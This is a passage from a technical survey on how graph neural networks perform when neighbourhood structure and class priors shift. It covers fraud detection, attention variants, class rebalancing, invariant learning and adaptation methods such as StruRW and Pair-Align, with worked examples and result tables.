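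Lu and colleagues trained on well-connected papers in Cora and tested on papers with few links. During training, they tracked how much information the network's representations held about the labels. This amount settled without the shift but kept fluctuating under it, both in a graph convolutional network and in a method designed to resist shifts.

The block model gives a reason to expect trouble from this kind of split. In the earlier example with 90 per cent pure neighbourhoods, averaging helped a lot with ten neighbours but did slight harm with two.

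Newer work mostly follows the same pattern. In *Complementary Supervised and Self-Supervised Representations for Out-of-Distribution Graph Learning*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) test their method on four benchmarks, including the Bitcoin data, with shifts over time or between networks. They mainly claim that it outperforms other methods for training graph networks under shift.

### A guarantee when the link probabilities change

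The strongest theoretical argument for graph networks comes from Baranwal and colleagues. They take a classifier that averages each node's features with its neighbours' and then applies logistic regression, with a limit $R$ on the length of the weight vector. They train it on one block-model graph with two classes of equal expected size and link probabilities $p$ and $q$. They then apply it, unchanged, to a new graph with probabilities $p'$ and $q'$. With probability approaching 1 as the graphs grow, the loss on the new graph is at most about

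$$C \exp\!\left(-\frac{R}{2}\,\lVert \mu-\nu \rVert\,\frac{p'-q'}{p'+q'}\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $\nu$ are the class means of the features and $C$ is a constant. The number of misclassified nodes then goes to zero as well. With $m$ features for each node, the conditions are:

- The two graphs have the same class means, the same noise and classes of equal expected size.
- In each graph, the number of nodes $n$ grows faster than $m \log m$ but no faster than some fixed power of $m$.
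- In each graph, both link probabilities are of a larger order than $(\log n)^2/n$.
- In each graph, $(p-q)/(p+q)$ stays above some fixed positive number.

The printed theorem sets no minimum distance between the class means, but the proof assumes one. A minimum is necessary because averaging can't separate classes whose means are too close.

The proof works because the best boundary after averaging is the perpendicular bisector of the segment joining the two class means, whatever $p$ and $q$ are.

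This argument needs classes of equal size, because otherwise the midpoint moves with the class prior. The theorem also assumes many neighbours. For a graph of 200,000 nodes, $(\log n)^2$ is about 150, while a Bitcoin transaction in the Elliptic data has 2.3 neighbours on average. The condition concerns growth rather than any one graph, but it clearly does not describe sparse payment graphs.

Baranwal and colleagues also compared averaging with logistic regression on the same features and no graph. They trained on graphs of 400 nodes with $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.1$, so each node had about 120 neighbours, and tested on graphs with other link probabilities $p'$ and $q'$. When the class means were two noise units apart, averaging gave a much lower test error even with $q'$ close to $p'$. When they were sixteen units apart, the classifier without a graph almost never made a mistake. Averaging then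 did better only while $q'$ was much smaller than $p'$, and did worse as the two got closer.

They repeated this on real features and graphs. For each of two classes in Cora, Pubmed and a network of Wikipedia pages, they trained the classifier to separate that class from the rest. After training they added random links between the classes and left the features alone, which makes this a clean conditional structure shift. In five of the six cases the graph helped at first, but adding enough links could make it harmful. In the sixth case the graph did harm even before they added any links. Both classifiers got only about 8 per cent of nodes wrong there, so the features were already good.

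### When the features move and the wiring does not

Wei, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Non-linearity in Graph Neural Networks from the Perspective of Bayesian Inference*, study a different shift, which is a feature shift in the terms used here. They keep $p$ and $q$ fixed and rotate the two class means slightly around their midpoint, which changes the direction between the means but not the distance.

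Wei and colleagues compare two ways of using the neighbours' evidence. The first adds it up with a single weight. The second limits how much each neighbour can contribute, and they derive the limit from the block model. To find the most probable joint labelling of a node and its neighbours, the best rule takes the log-odds of the plus class given each neighbour's features and caps them at $\log(p/q)$ in either direction. When $p = 9q$, a neighbour can shift the odds by a factor of nine at most, however extreme its features are. When $p = q$, it contributes nothing. Two ReLU functions, which replace negative numbers with zero, can compute this limit exactly, so an ordinary graph network can learn it.

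As the graph grows, the rotation adds the same amount of error to both rules when the features are weak. When the features are informative, the error it adds to the limited rule becomes negligible compared with the error it adds to the plain sum. Simulations agreed with these results. Wei and colleagues add that real features are often too weak for the difference between the rules to be large.

The comparison under shift includes no graph-free model, so we can learn from it how to do message passing under a feature shift, but not whether to do it. The closest evidence on whether to do it is the result of Zhu and colleagues described earlier, where averaging magnified a feature shift and graph convolutions lost their advantage over a perceptron.

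### Message passing added only after training

*Graph Neural Networks are Inherently Good Generalizers* (2022) trains an ordinary perceptron without edges, then inserts message-passing layers when applying it to the test nodes. This hybrid does better than the perceptron and about as well as a graph network that uses the edges in both training and testing. Because the hybrid has the same weights as the perceptron, its gain over the perceptron comes entirely from averaging at test time. The comparison is closely matched, but the paper mainly studies how networks handle unseen nodes in general, not what happens after a particular shift.

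The block model shows why averaging only at test time can work. A perceptron trained on features with means of ±1 learns a cut-off at zero, which is also the right cut-off for the neighbours' mean. When each node has ten neighbours and on average 90 per cent of them share its class, averaging at test time cuts the error from 15.9 to 1.5 per cent with no further training. The method fails if most neighbours are of the other class, because the averages then have the wrong sign and the error rises to 98.5 per cent.

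Adding message passing to a model trained without it can also fail for a rare class. In the ten-to-one example, the minority's neighbourhood averages centre on −0.33, so the perceptron's cut-off at zero would identify about 22 per cent of minority nodes with ten neighbours, compared with 84 per cent from their own features. A network trained with the edges can learn a lower cut-off. Adding message passing after training is itself a kind of shift, and it is harmless only if the classes are balanced and linked nodes mostly share a label.

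### Why the results differ

Most of these results make sense once we know three things about the shifted data: how pure the neighbourhoods are, how many neighbours a node has and how good its own features are. For two classes of equal size, the break-even condition from the block model rearranges to

$$2h-1 > \sqrt{\frac{1+s^2}{d+s^2}}$$

where $h$ is the same-label share after the shift, $d$ the number of neighbours and $s$ the distance from a class mean to the midpoint in noise units. The neighbours' mean beats the node's own feature as long as this holds. The next table gives the same-label share needed.

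| Error from own feature | 2 neighbours | 10 neighbours | 100 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30.9% ($s = 0.5$) | 87% | 67% | 56% |
| 15.9% ($s = 1$) | 91% | 71% | 57% |
| 2.3% ($s = 2$) | 96% | 80% | 61% |

If each node has a hundred neighbours, averaging can still be worthwhile after the graph loses most of its homophily, but with only two neighbours per node, even a small loss can make it not worthwhile. This fits the experiments of Baranwal and colleagues, in which averaging over more than a hundred neighbours still helped after large changes in wiring when the features were weak, but did harm after smaller changes when they were strong.

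Several of the real graphs also roughly fit the table. In the graph of shop products, the median node has 45 neighbours, and the trees reach 47 per cent accuracy, so the features leave much to learn. The network kept most of its lead there. In the graph of artists, the median node has two neighbours, and the network's lead on explicit work was small both before and after the shift. Amazon's reviewers have hundreds of neighbours, but averaging removes nearly all of the class gap and logistic regression already does well, so standard graph networks have little to gain. Payments on PaySim and in Bitcoin combine informative features with few neighbours, which is the worst combination in the table for averaging.

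The condition is too lenient for fraud detection because it assumes the threshold from training is still right, and a fall in the prior can make that threshold wrong. It is too strict for networks that also keep a node's own features.

Predicting social media users' regions is an exception that the three quantities don't explain. The graph scores 0.98 out of a maximum of 1 on a homophily measure that corrects for the number and size of the classes. Its median user has 13 friends, and the users' own features are almost useless for predicting where they live. All of this should favour averaging, yet the attention network's accuracy fell from 46.7 per cent on randomly chosen users to 13.4 per cent on later ones, the steepest fall in the benchmark. About 7 of those 33 points came from hiding the later users during training. One possible reason for the rest is that a random split puts training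 users in every circle of friends, so test users have neighbourhoods similar to those in training, whereas people who join later may bring circles that were absent from training.

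## Can training make a network less dependent on misleading neighbours?

Changes to a network's design or training can reduce the harm from misleading neighbours, but researchers have tested most of them only on nodes whose neighbourhoods resemble those in training. Anyone who makes these changes before deployment also has to guess how the neighbourhoods will change. The simplest precaution is to make sure the network can ignore a node's neighbours altogether.

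### Keeping a node's own features separate

GraphSAGE gives a node's own features and its neighbours' mean separate weights, so training can make it less dependent on misleading neighbours. *Partitioning Message Passing for Graph Fraud Detection* (Zhuo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared it with a graph convolutional network on four fraud graphs, using 40 per cent of the nodes for training. GraphSAGE had the higher AUC on all four: 0.894 against 0.598 on Yelp, 0.932 against 0.837 on Amazon, 0.951 against 0.933 on T-Finance and 0.942 against 0.760 on T-Social. The training and test nodes came from the same graphs, so these figures don't measure resistance to distribution shift. The closest evidence on that comes from Bazhenov's website graph, where GraphSAGE lost a much smaller part of its average precision on later nodes than the graph convolutional network did.

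Separate weights keep the node's own features intact, but training still determines how much they affect the prediction. In the earlier example of a falling illicit share, a classifier with both inputs still lost most of its recall because it had learned to rely mostly on the neighbours.

Graph attention could in principle learn to give the neighbours almost no weight. Mustafa and Burkholz (2024), in *GATE*, show why this is hard in practice. Attention uses the same rule to score a node's own features and its neighbours' features. Suppose two linked nodes have hidden values of 3 and 1, and the score for a pair is $a$ times the sum of the two values. The first node then scores itself $6a$ and its neighbour $4a$, while the second scores itself $2a$ and its neighbour $4a$. With $a = 1$, after the softmax, the first node gives its neighbour about a seventh of the weight it gives itself, but the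 second gives its neighbour about seven times the weight it gives itself. With $a = -1$, these ratios swap. For both nodes to ignore each other, the network needs many hidden values and large attention parameters.

Training rarely makes a network less dependent on misleading neighbours. For each hidden value, the squared size of the incoming weights, minus both the squared attention parameter and the squared size of the outgoing weights, stays almost constant during training. The attention parameters therefore can't grow much unless the other weights change too, and large weights are slow to adjust.

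GATE uses one attention parameter for the node itself and another for its neighbours. If these are 1 and −1, the first node in the example scores itself 6 and its neighbour −4, and the second scores itself 2 and its neighbour −4, so each nearly ignores the other. Mustafa and Burkholz tested GATE on graphs where each node's features gave away its label and the neighbours were only a distraction. GATE eventually classified every test node correctly in all but one setting, while standard attention did so in only some. On real heterophilic graphs GATE often beat standard attention, and on homophilic ones it was competitive.

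GATE also classified 79.6 per cent of the test papers in ogbn-arxiv correctly. In the usual split of that graph, the test papers are newer than the training papers, but a single score can't show how much the change of period reduced accuracy.

### A signal for when to override the neighbours

Kim and colleagues went further in their work on shifters, the nodes that have just changed class. Their classifier also receives an estimate of the probability of such a change, which a small network computes from three main signals:

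- how far the node's features have moved since the previous snapshot
- how far the average of its neighbours' features has moved
- how strongly its previous neighbours matched the class that the model predicted for it then

During training, a penalty also pulls each shifter's representation toward its new class, most strongly when few of the shifter's neighbours share the new label.

On the later test snapshots, accuracy on shifters rose in all 21 combinations of the seven networks and three datasets. For a graph convolutional network with a memory of earlier snapshots, it rose from 63.9 to 82.3 per cent on the researchers, from 58.2 to 70.1 on the news readers and from 50.1 to 80.1 on the music listeners. Accuracy on the other nodes never fell by more than 0.8 points. The gains were largest for shifters whose neighbours had misled the network most. Accuracy rose from 3 to 43 per cent on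 shifters whose representations had been closest to their old class, but did not improve on those already clearly closer to the new class.

Some of the improvement had little to do with detecting change. With an ordinary graph convolutional network on the music data, accuracy also rose by 20 points on the nodes that had not changed class, so the extra inputs helped in general. The method also needs a history for every node. It could follow a bank account from month to month, but not a Bitcoin transaction, which happens once.

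### When attention can tell neighbours apart

A network that keeps using neighbours could still give more weight to those in the same class as the node being classified. It would have to predict from the features of two linked nodes whether they share a class. If the classes are centred on +1 and −1, the two features tend to have the same sign when the nodes share a class and opposite signs when they don't. The scoring rule in the original graph attention network has only one layer and can't separate these cases, so Fountoulakis and colleagues use a two-layer rule that compares the signs.

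They prove that this rule sorts every edge correctly when the distance between the class means is much larger than the noise times $\sqrt{\log n}$, where $n$ is the number of nodes. But when the classes are that far apart, the features alone classify every node correctly. When the distance is only a constant multiple of the noise, every attention rule mistakes at least a share $2\,\Phi_c(\kappa)^2$ of the mixed edges for same-class ones. Here $\kappa$ is the distance from a class mean to the midpoint, in units of the noise, and $\Phi_c(\kappa)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds $\kappa$. For $\kappa = 1$, as in the running example, this minimum is 5 per cent, while comparing signs misjudges 27 per cent of the edges.

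Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Attention is Not Always Beneficial*, work out when such an imperfect rule is worth using. Their rule gives a neighbour a score of $t$ if its feature has the same sign as the node's and $-t$ if not, so $t$ sets the strength of the attention, and $t = 0$ is the plain mean. When the features are very clear, averaging preserves this fraction of the centroid gap:

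$$\frac{p\,e^{t} - q\,e^{-t}}{p\,e^{t} + q\,e^{-t}}$$

If same-class links are 1.5 times as likely as mixed ones, the fraction is 0.2 for the plain mean, 0.83 for $t = 1$ and 0.98 for $t = 2$.

Stronger attention does harm when features are noisy. The node's own noise affects the weights of all its neighbours, so adding neighbours doesn't average out the resulting error. The running example shows both cases. Each node has ten neighbours and $\kappa = 1$, and the strongest attention keeps only the neighbours whose features have the same sign as the node's own.

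| Same-label share | Error with equal weights | Error with the strongest attention |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.5% | 15% |
| 0.6 | 33% | 16% |

The strongest attention gives nearly the same error as using the node's own feature alone (15.9 per cent), because a node that keeps only neighbours on its own side of zero almost always stays on that side.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues saw the same trade-off on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed when they added noise to the features. Attention was more accurate than graph convolution when there was little noise, but less accurate as the noise grew. A network with a graph convolution layer followed by an attention layer stayed accurate at every noise level, because the first layer reduced the noise in the features before the second compared them. They varied the noise but did not change the graph after training.

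The best evidence on how attention performs after a shift comes from Bazhenov's time-based splits. In predicting users' regions and product prices, the attention network kept a larger share of its lead over tree-based models than the graph convolutional network did.

### Why a learned weighting goes stale

Fountoulakis and colleagues prove that attention can always do at least as well as both the plain mean and a linear classifier on the node's own features. A single parameter moves it between the two. However, the guarantee is for the best setting on a given graph, and training chooses the setting using the training graph. In the table above, a network trained on the first graph would learn to weight its neighbours about equally. If the same-label share then fell to 0.6, its error would be 33 per cent, although another setting would give 16 per cent.

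The best rule for judging a single edge has the same weakness. With means of ±1 and noise of 1, Fountoulakis and colleagues' formula for it says that two linked nodes with features $x_i$ and $x_j$ probably share a class if

$$p \cosh(x_i + x_j) > q \cosh(x_i - x_j)$$

The function cosh equals 1 at zero and grows in both directions. For two linked payments with features +1 and −1, the left side is $p$ and the right side is $3.76q$. If same-class links are nine times as likely as mixed ones, the payments have a 71 per cent chance of sharing a class, so the edge is worth keeping. If same-class links are only 1.5 times as likely, the chance is 29 per cent. The features are the same in both cases, so a network with fixed weights would treat the edge the same way.

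A fall in the class prior can also make a rule for choosing neighbours fail, even if it judges each neighbour as accurately as before. Suppose an illicit payment keeps only neighbours with features above zero, which passes 84 per cent of illicit neighbours and 16 per cent of licit ones. In the earlier example, where the illicit share falls from 11.6 to 0.3 per cent, the illicit share of the neighbours that pass falls from 87 to 14 per cent. Softer attention reduces the influence of licit neighbours but does not remove it. For illicit payments with a feature above zero, the weighted mean with $t = 1$ falls from about 0.96 to −0.10, while the plain mean falls from 0.14 to −0.94.

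Gao and colleagues make a related objection to fraud detectors that drop edges between dissimilar nodes. Dropping these edges narrows the difference between the neighbourhoods of fraudulent and honest nodes, but not the difference between training and test neighbourhoods.

### Different functions for different neighbours

Zhuo and colleagues argue against removing neighbours at all, because a network has to predict an unlabelled neighbour's class before deciding whether to drop it, and its errors accumulate. Their method, partitioning message passing, keeps every neighbour but multiplies the representations of fraudulent neighbours by one weight matrix and those of honest neighbours by another. For unlabelled neighbours, it uses a blend of the two matrices, in proportions that a small network computes from the central node's representation. A further step adapts both matrices to the central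 node.

Payment A from the opening example has one illicit neighbour with an amount of 6 and two licit ones with amounts of 2 and 1. With a weight of 1 for illicit neighbours and 0.1 for licit ones, the sum is 6 + 0.3 = 6.3. If none of the three had a label and the blend were 80 per cent illicit, each neighbour, licit or illicit, would get a weight of 0.82, and the sum would be 7.4.

The next table compares the AUC of the method with that of GraphSAGE, which it extends, when 40 or 1 per cent of the nodes are available for training.

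| Graph | Average neighbours | GraphSAGE, 40% | Partitioned, 40% | GraphSAGE, 1% | Partitioned, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 167 | 0.894 | 0.940 | 0.826 | 0.839 |
| Amazon | 740 | 0.932 | 0.976 | 0.875 | 0.918 |
| T-Finance | 1,078 | 0.951 | 0.971 | 0.925 | 0.938 |
| T-Social | 25 | 0.942 | 0.996 | 0.889 | 0.971 |

When 40 per cent of nodes were used for training, separate matrices alone gave most of the gain on Yelp and Amazon and a little under half of it on T-Finance. On a month of transactions from the company Grab, the method had an AUC of 0.9982, compared with 0.9979 for the next best detector.

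The test nodes in all these experiments come from the training graph, so they can have many labelled neighbours. An average Yelp review has about 67 when 40 per cent of the nodes are used for training. A new payment, however, is mostly linked to other new payments, which nobody has labelled yet. In the Bitcoin data no edges join different time steps, so a transaction in the test period would have no labelled neighbours, and the method would use the blend for all of them. The T-Social result is somewhat encouraging for this case. With 1 per cent of nodes used for training, the graph has an average of only 0.25 labelled neighbours per node, yet the gain over GraphSAGE is the largest in the table. But the blend is still a fixed function of the central node, learned to suit the mix of unlabelled neighbours in the training graph.

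### Rebalancing the classes

Other methods leave message passing unchanged and try to compensate for the shortage of minority nodes. Reweighting gives errors on the rare class more weight during training, which corrects loss bias but not wiring bias. SMOTE creates synthetic minority examples by interpolating between real ones. GraphSMOTE does the same with learned representations and trains a predictor to choose links for the new nodes. GraphENS creates both synthetic nodes and their neighbourhoods, which it forms by mixing the neighbourhoods of existing nodes.

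Liu, Qiu and colleagues change the wiring instead. Their method, BAT, looks for nodes that their neighbours have probably misled and links them to stand-ins for other classes. Each round of training has six steps:

1. The current network predicts class probabilities for every node.
2. Each node gets a risk score, which is one minus its highest probability. For a node predicted to be in a rare class, BAT scales the score down by the ratio of that class's labelled nodes to those of the largest class.
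3. BAT estimates which other class each node might belong to, either from the node's remaining probabilities or from the predicted classes of its neighbours.
4. It adds one virtual node per class, whose features are the average over all nodes predicted to be in that class.
5. It links each node at random to the virtual nodes of its likely alternative classes. The total probability of a link is the amount by which the node's risk exceeds the average for its predicted class, or zero if it doesn't.
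6. The network updates its weights on the enlarged graph.

Suppose there are ten labelled licit payments for every illicit one, and the network classifies a payment as licit with 60 per cent confidence. The payment's risk is 0.4. If the average risk for predicted licit payments is 0.1, BAT links this one to the virtual illicit node with a probability of 0.3. A payment classified as illicit with the same confidence has a risk of only 0.04, so BAT rarely links it to a virtual node.

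They made half the classes in each graph rare in the training set, at a ratio of ten to one. The table gives the balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) of a graph convolutional network, in per cent. The BAT version shown uses the neighbours' predicted classes in step 3.

| Correction | Cora | Cora, with BAT | Citeseer | Citeseer, with BAT | Pubmed | Pubmed, with BAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
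| None | 61.6 | 69.8 | 37.6 | 55.4 | 64.2 | 67.6 |
| Reweighting | 67.7 | 72.1 | 42.5 | 58.4 | 71.2 | 73.4 |
| SMOTE | 58.3 | 73.9 | 39.3 | 62.0 | 64.4 | 73.1 |
| GraphSMOTE | 68.0 | 71.6 | 45.1 | 57.6 | 74.0 | 76.6 |
| GraphENS | 70.1 | 72.6 | 56.0 | 62.7 | 73.7 | 76.9 |

BAT improved the score in every case, especially where the original score was low. But the experiments used citation graphs, where neighbours mostly share a label, and the test nodes came from the same graph as the training nodes. Classes were rare only in the training labels, so the neighbourhoods did not change between training and testing.

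The finished classifier runs on the original graph, without the virtual nodes. In the earlier ten-to-one example, a minority node's neighbours have an average of −0.33. During training, a link to a virtual minority node with a feature of +1 raises this to 0.11 if the real node has two neighbours, and to −0.21 if it has ten. After training, the average is −0.33 again. Training with the virtual links can improve the network's weights, but it doesn't stop a new payment's neighbours from distorting its average.

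GraphSB, the method of Wang and colleagues, adds links between existing nodes before it creates synthetic ones. It looks for nodes that, judged by their own features, most likely belong to a majority class and next most likely to a minority class, but whose neighbours' features favour the minority class. It links each one to the most similar labelled minority node if the two are more alike than that labelled node and its existing neighbours are on average. Several rounds of averaging then spread the effect of the new links. Adding this step to existing methods raised their accuracy by an average of 4.57 per cent on imbalanced benchmarks, but this figure does not compare accuracy before and after a shift.

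GraphSB's selection rule excludes the nodes that averaging harms most. It doesn't select a fraudulent payment surrounded by honest ones, because the neighbours' features resemble those of the majority class. GraphSB therefore helps minority nodes with ambiguous features and good neighbours, whereas the problem in a fraud graph is nodes with informative features and misleading neighbours.

### Training for features that hold across environments

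None of these methods explicitly prepares a network for change. Invariant learning does, by training on several versions of the data, called environments, and favouring patterns that predict the label equally well in all of them. *Handling Distribution Shifts on Graphs* (2022) introduced a version for predictions about nodes, called EERM. It minimises a combination of the average error over the environments and the variance of the error between them:

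$$\text{mean}_e(L_e) + \lambda\,\text{var}_e(L_e)$$

Here $L_e$ is the training loss in environment $e$, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the variance. Suppose a network that relies on neighbours has losses of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 in three environments, and one that relies on the node's own features has a loss of 0.45 in each. The first has the lower average, 0.40, but its variance is 0.08. With $\lambda = 1$ the totals are 0.48 and 0.45, so training favours the second network.

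A single training graph provides only one environment, so EERM has to generate others. *Generative Risk Minimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* (2025) describes EERM as training a generator to produce environments between which the network's loss varies as much as possible. If none of these environments changes how minority nodes link to the majority, training does not push the network to rely less on its neighbours. *GraphMETRO* (2023) notes that what such methods learn about possible shifts depends largely on the environments they construct. *Unleashing the Power of Graph Data Augmentation on Covariate Distribution Shift* (2022) adds that EERM has no measure of how much its environments differ. Lu and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that requiring invariance everywhere may suppress neighbourhood patterns that help tell nodes apart.

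Even with the right environments, a network that learns to ignore its neighbours performs worse for as long as the graph stays the same. In the example of a falling illicit share, the classifier that used only a payment's own feature kept its recall when the share fell, but before then it raised about five times as many false alarms as the one that also used the neighbours.

Kim and colleagues compared EERM with an ordinary graph convolutional network, training both on each early snapshot in turn and testing them on later ones. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

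| Dataset | Graph convolution, shifters | EERM, shifters | Graph convolution, other nodes | EERM, other nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP-S | 71.8 | 73.6 | 96.1 | 96.3 |
| GossipCop | 52.8 | 52.5 | 75.6 | 76.1 |
| Music | 46.3 | 44.0 | 73.6 | 73.8 |

EERM made almost no difference. Shifters are hard for it because it targets changes between whole environments, not changes in single nodes, but it also gained at most half a point on the other nodes. Papers on its successors report better results on other benchmarks. Lu and colleagues' method adjusts the signals during message passing and separates the part of a representation that nodes of the same class share from interference by other classes. It outperformed strong baselines under several kinds of shift.

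Gao and colleagues designed their detector for the shift they had found on Amazon, where fraudulent users had fewer fraudulent neighbours in the test data than in training. The detector measures how strongly each hidden feature affects the prediction. Training keeps the most influential features close to a typical profile of the node's class, so that neighbours can't shift them away from it. The remaining features are allowed to resemble those of the neighbours, which helps the detector classify honest users.

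This protection reduces performance little when nothing has shifted. In Zhuo and colleagues' comparison on ordinary splits, the detector's AUC was 0.903 on Yelp and 0.971 on Amazon, within half a point of the best earlier detector. Gao and colleagues report that its advantage was greatest on their constructed splits, which favour training nodes with many same-class neighbours. The detector was built to resist exactly that change, so a natural shift, which may also alter the fraudsters' features, would be a harder test.

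## Can a trained network be corrected after its neighbourhoods have changed?

The people running a deployed network usually have the new graph's features and edges, but few or none of its labels. Some still have the training data, and others have only the network's weights. All of them have to guess the missing labels before they can tell how the neighbourhoods have changed.

### Correcting for a new class prior

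Earlier, dividing each payment's odds of fraud by 44 corrected a graph-free model for a lower class prior. The general form of this correction is Bayes' rule. If the prior of class $y$ changes from $\pi_y$ to $\pi'_y$, the corrected probability for an item with features $x$ is

$$P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\,\pi'_y/\pi_y}{\sum_k P_{\text{old}}(k \mid x)\,\pi'_k/\pi_k}$$

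In the earlier example, the illicit share falls from 11.6 to 0.3 per cent. A payment that the classifier rated 90 per cent likely to be illicit gets a score of 0.9 × 0.026 = 0.023 for illicit and 0.1 × 1.13 = 0.113 for licit. Dividing the illicit score by the sum of the two gives a corrected probability of 17 per cent that the payment is illicit.

The formula fails for a neighbours' mean because the mean is weaker evidence after the shift than in training. In the same example, a mean of zero is nearly 60 times as common among illicit payments as among licit ones before the fall, but only about 3 times as common after it. The old classifier would rate such a payment 88 per cent likely to be illicit. The formula lowers this to about 15 per cent, but the true figure is under 1 per cent.

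Correcting the network also requires an estimate of the new prior, and the share of cases a classifier flags can be far from it. A graph-free classifier that catches 84 per cent of illicit payments and wrongly flags 16 per cent of licit ones will flag 16.2 per cent of all payments when 0.3 per cent are illicit. The standard remedy is to calculate the true share from the error rates measured in training, which gives (0.162 − 0.16)/(0.84 − 0.16) = 0.003. This method is correct, but in a sample of 10,000 payments, chance variation in the number of flags gives the estimate a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points, which is more than the share itself.

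The remedy fails at any sample size for a classifier that uses the neighbours' mean, because its error rates have changed too. In training, that classifier caught 89 per cent of illicit payments and wrongly flagged 4.4 per cent of licit ones. After the fall, it flags 3.4 per cent of all payments, and the same calculation with the training error rates gives an illicit share of about −1.2 per cent, which is impossible.

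### Reweighting the training edges

If the training data is still available, one can change the old neighbourhoods to resemble the new ones and continue training. Liu, Li and colleagues do this with structural reweighting (StruRW). The network first trains normally for a while and then predicts labels for the new graph. StruRW uses these labels to estimate the rate at which each pair of classes links, which is the number of edges between classes $i$ and $j$ divided by the product of the class sizes. If this rate is $B_{ij}$ in the training graph and $B'_{ij}$ in the new one, every message from a class $j$ neighbour to a class $i$ node in the training graph gets the weight $B'_{ij}/B_{ij}$. Training continues on the reweighted graph, and StruRW updates the weights every few rounds.

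Suppose 100 of 1,000 training payments are illicit. Illicit payments link to each other with probability 0.02 and to licit ones with probability 0.002, so an illicit payment has on average 2 illicit neighbours and 1.8 licit ones. In a new graph of the same size, the network also labels 100 payments as illicit. These payments have 25 edges among themselves and 360 to payments labelled licit. The estimated link probabilities are now 50/(100 × 100) = 0.005 within the illicit class, counting each edge from both ends, and 360/(100 × 900) = 0.004 between the classes.

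For an illicit training payment, each illicit neighbour therefore gets a weight of 0.25 and each licit neighbour a weight of 2. The 2 illicit neighbours count as 0.5 and the 1.8 licit ones as 3.6, so the illicit share of the average falls from 53 to 12 per cent, as in the new graph. The network can then learn to recognise illicit payments whose neighbours are mostly licit. Because predicted labels may be wrong, a setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 moves the weights toward 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, they would be 0.625 and 1.5.

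StruRW did best in tests that matched its assumptions. On synthetic graphs with three equal classes, links between classes were eight times as common in the training graph as in the new one. Ordinary training reached 37 per cent accuracy on the new graph, while the best rival method reached 68 per cent and StruRW with ordinary training reached 85 per cent. When a network was trained on one citation database and tested on another, StruRW raised accuracy from 62.5 to 70.2 per cent, but it added less than half a point when the databases were swapped. It lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on one of two tests with papers from a later period.

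These tests also gave StruRW the true labels of a fifth of the new graph's nodes. StruRW used them alongside predicted labels to estimate the graph's link rates, and the team used them to choose the best version of each model.

StruRW also makes no correction when a rare class, such as illicit payments, becomes rarer but the linking rules stay the same, because every $B'_{ij}$ then equals $B_{ij}$ and all the weights are 1. In the earlier example, the illicit share of an illicit payment's neighbours would fall from 57 to 3 per cent, but StruRW would leave the training graph unchanged.

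### Separate weights for neighbours and labels

Pair-Align, the later method of Liu, Zou and colleagues, covers this case. It uses two sets of weights. The first corrects the neighbour label distribution:

$$\gamma_{ij} = \frac{P_{\text{new}}(\text{neighbour in } j \mid \text{node in } i)}{P_{\text{old}}(\text{neighbour in } j \mid \text{node in } i)}$$

When the illicit share falls as above, an illicit training payment's illicit neighbours get a weight of 0.05 and its licit neighbours a weight of 2.2. The second set of weights multiplies each class's training loss by the ratio of its new prior to its old one, which is 0.026 for illicit payments and 1.13 for licit ones. These are the same factors as in Bayes' rule. They suit a model that should make as few errors as possible, so a bank that cares more about missed fraud would still have to lower its threshold afterwards.

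Pair-Align corrects for errors in the predicted labels. Using training-graph edges whose true labels are known, it measures how often the network predicts each pair of labels for each true pair. It then solves for the mix of true pairs that would produce the predictions on the new graph. This is the calculation used above for the illicit share, applied to edges. Penalties pull the weights toward 1 and dampen the estimates for rare kinds of edge, where a few chance links could produce a very large weight.

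The theorem behind the neighbour weights assumes that edges form independently given the labels, as in the block model, and that any feature shift has already been corrected. It also assumes that each class's representations match across the two graphs before the layer where the weights are applied. Estimating the weights, however, requires the representations to match after the last layer, which the weights are supposed to achieve. Liu, Zou and colleagues therefore alternate between estimating the weights and improving the match, reasoning that each improvement makes the next estimate more accurate. The −1.2 per cent estimate above shows how inaccurate the first estimate can be when averaging has already moved the rare class.

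Pair-Align was tested on a graph of about 380,000 papers, split by country of publication, where the task was to predict each paper's venue. A network trained on American papers classified 26.9 per cent of Chinese ones correctly without adaptation, 31.6 per cent with StruRW and 40.1 per cent with Pair-Align. Pair-Align's neighbour weights alone reached 37.9 per cent, and its label weights alone reached 27.0 per cent.

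The effect of each set of weights is clearer in the particle-physics data. The network has to pick out particles from the main collision, and these become rarer as the number of background collisions rises. The table gives F1 for six changes in that number.

| Background collisions, training → new | No adaptation | StruRW | Neighbour weights only | Label weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
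| 10 → 30 | 48.2 | 52.4 | 56.0 | 46.8 | 55.5 |
| 10 → 50 | 48.7 | 47.3 | 50.8 | 48.5 | 51.4 |
| 30 → 140 | 18.8 | 37.8 | 40.3 | 36.3 | 40.5 |
| 30 → 10 | 64.2 | 67.7 | 58.4 | 67.1 | 68.3 |
| 50 → 10 | 70.1 | 70.9 | 61.0 | 71.2 | 71.2 |
| 140 → 30 | 33.0 | 37.8 | 37.2 | 46.4 | 51.2 |

When the background grew, the neighbour weights did most of the work. When it shrank from 30 or 50 collisions to 10, using them alone was 6 to 9 points worse than doing nothing. Liu, Zou and colleagues attribute the difference to label shift, which matters most when the training graph is the more imbalanced one. The label weights repaired the damage. (The bottom-left score is an average over very uneven runs, with a standard deviation of 29 points.)

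An independent comparison was less favourable to both methods. Liu, Zhang and colleagues ran 16 adaptation methods under the same conditions. They also built SimGDA, a family of simple graph networks trained with a penalty for giving the two graphs different representations. A2GNN, one of the 16, runs more rounds of averaging on the new graph than on the training graph. The scores below are accuracy in the first row, AUC in the next two and F1 averaged over the classes in the last two.

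| Training graph → new graph | StruRW | Pair-Align | SimGDA | A2GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, one database → another | 70.6 | 58.1 | 70.8 | 76.2 |
| Twitch users, Germany → Spain | 59.6 | 50.8 | 61.3 | 59.4 |
| Twitch users, Germany → Portugal | 58.7 | 52.0 | 58.3 | 61.8 |
| Papers, France → Japan | 22.1 | 23.3 | 18.6 | 26.2 |
| Papers, Japan → France | 12.9 | 23.7 | 15.2 | 25.8 |

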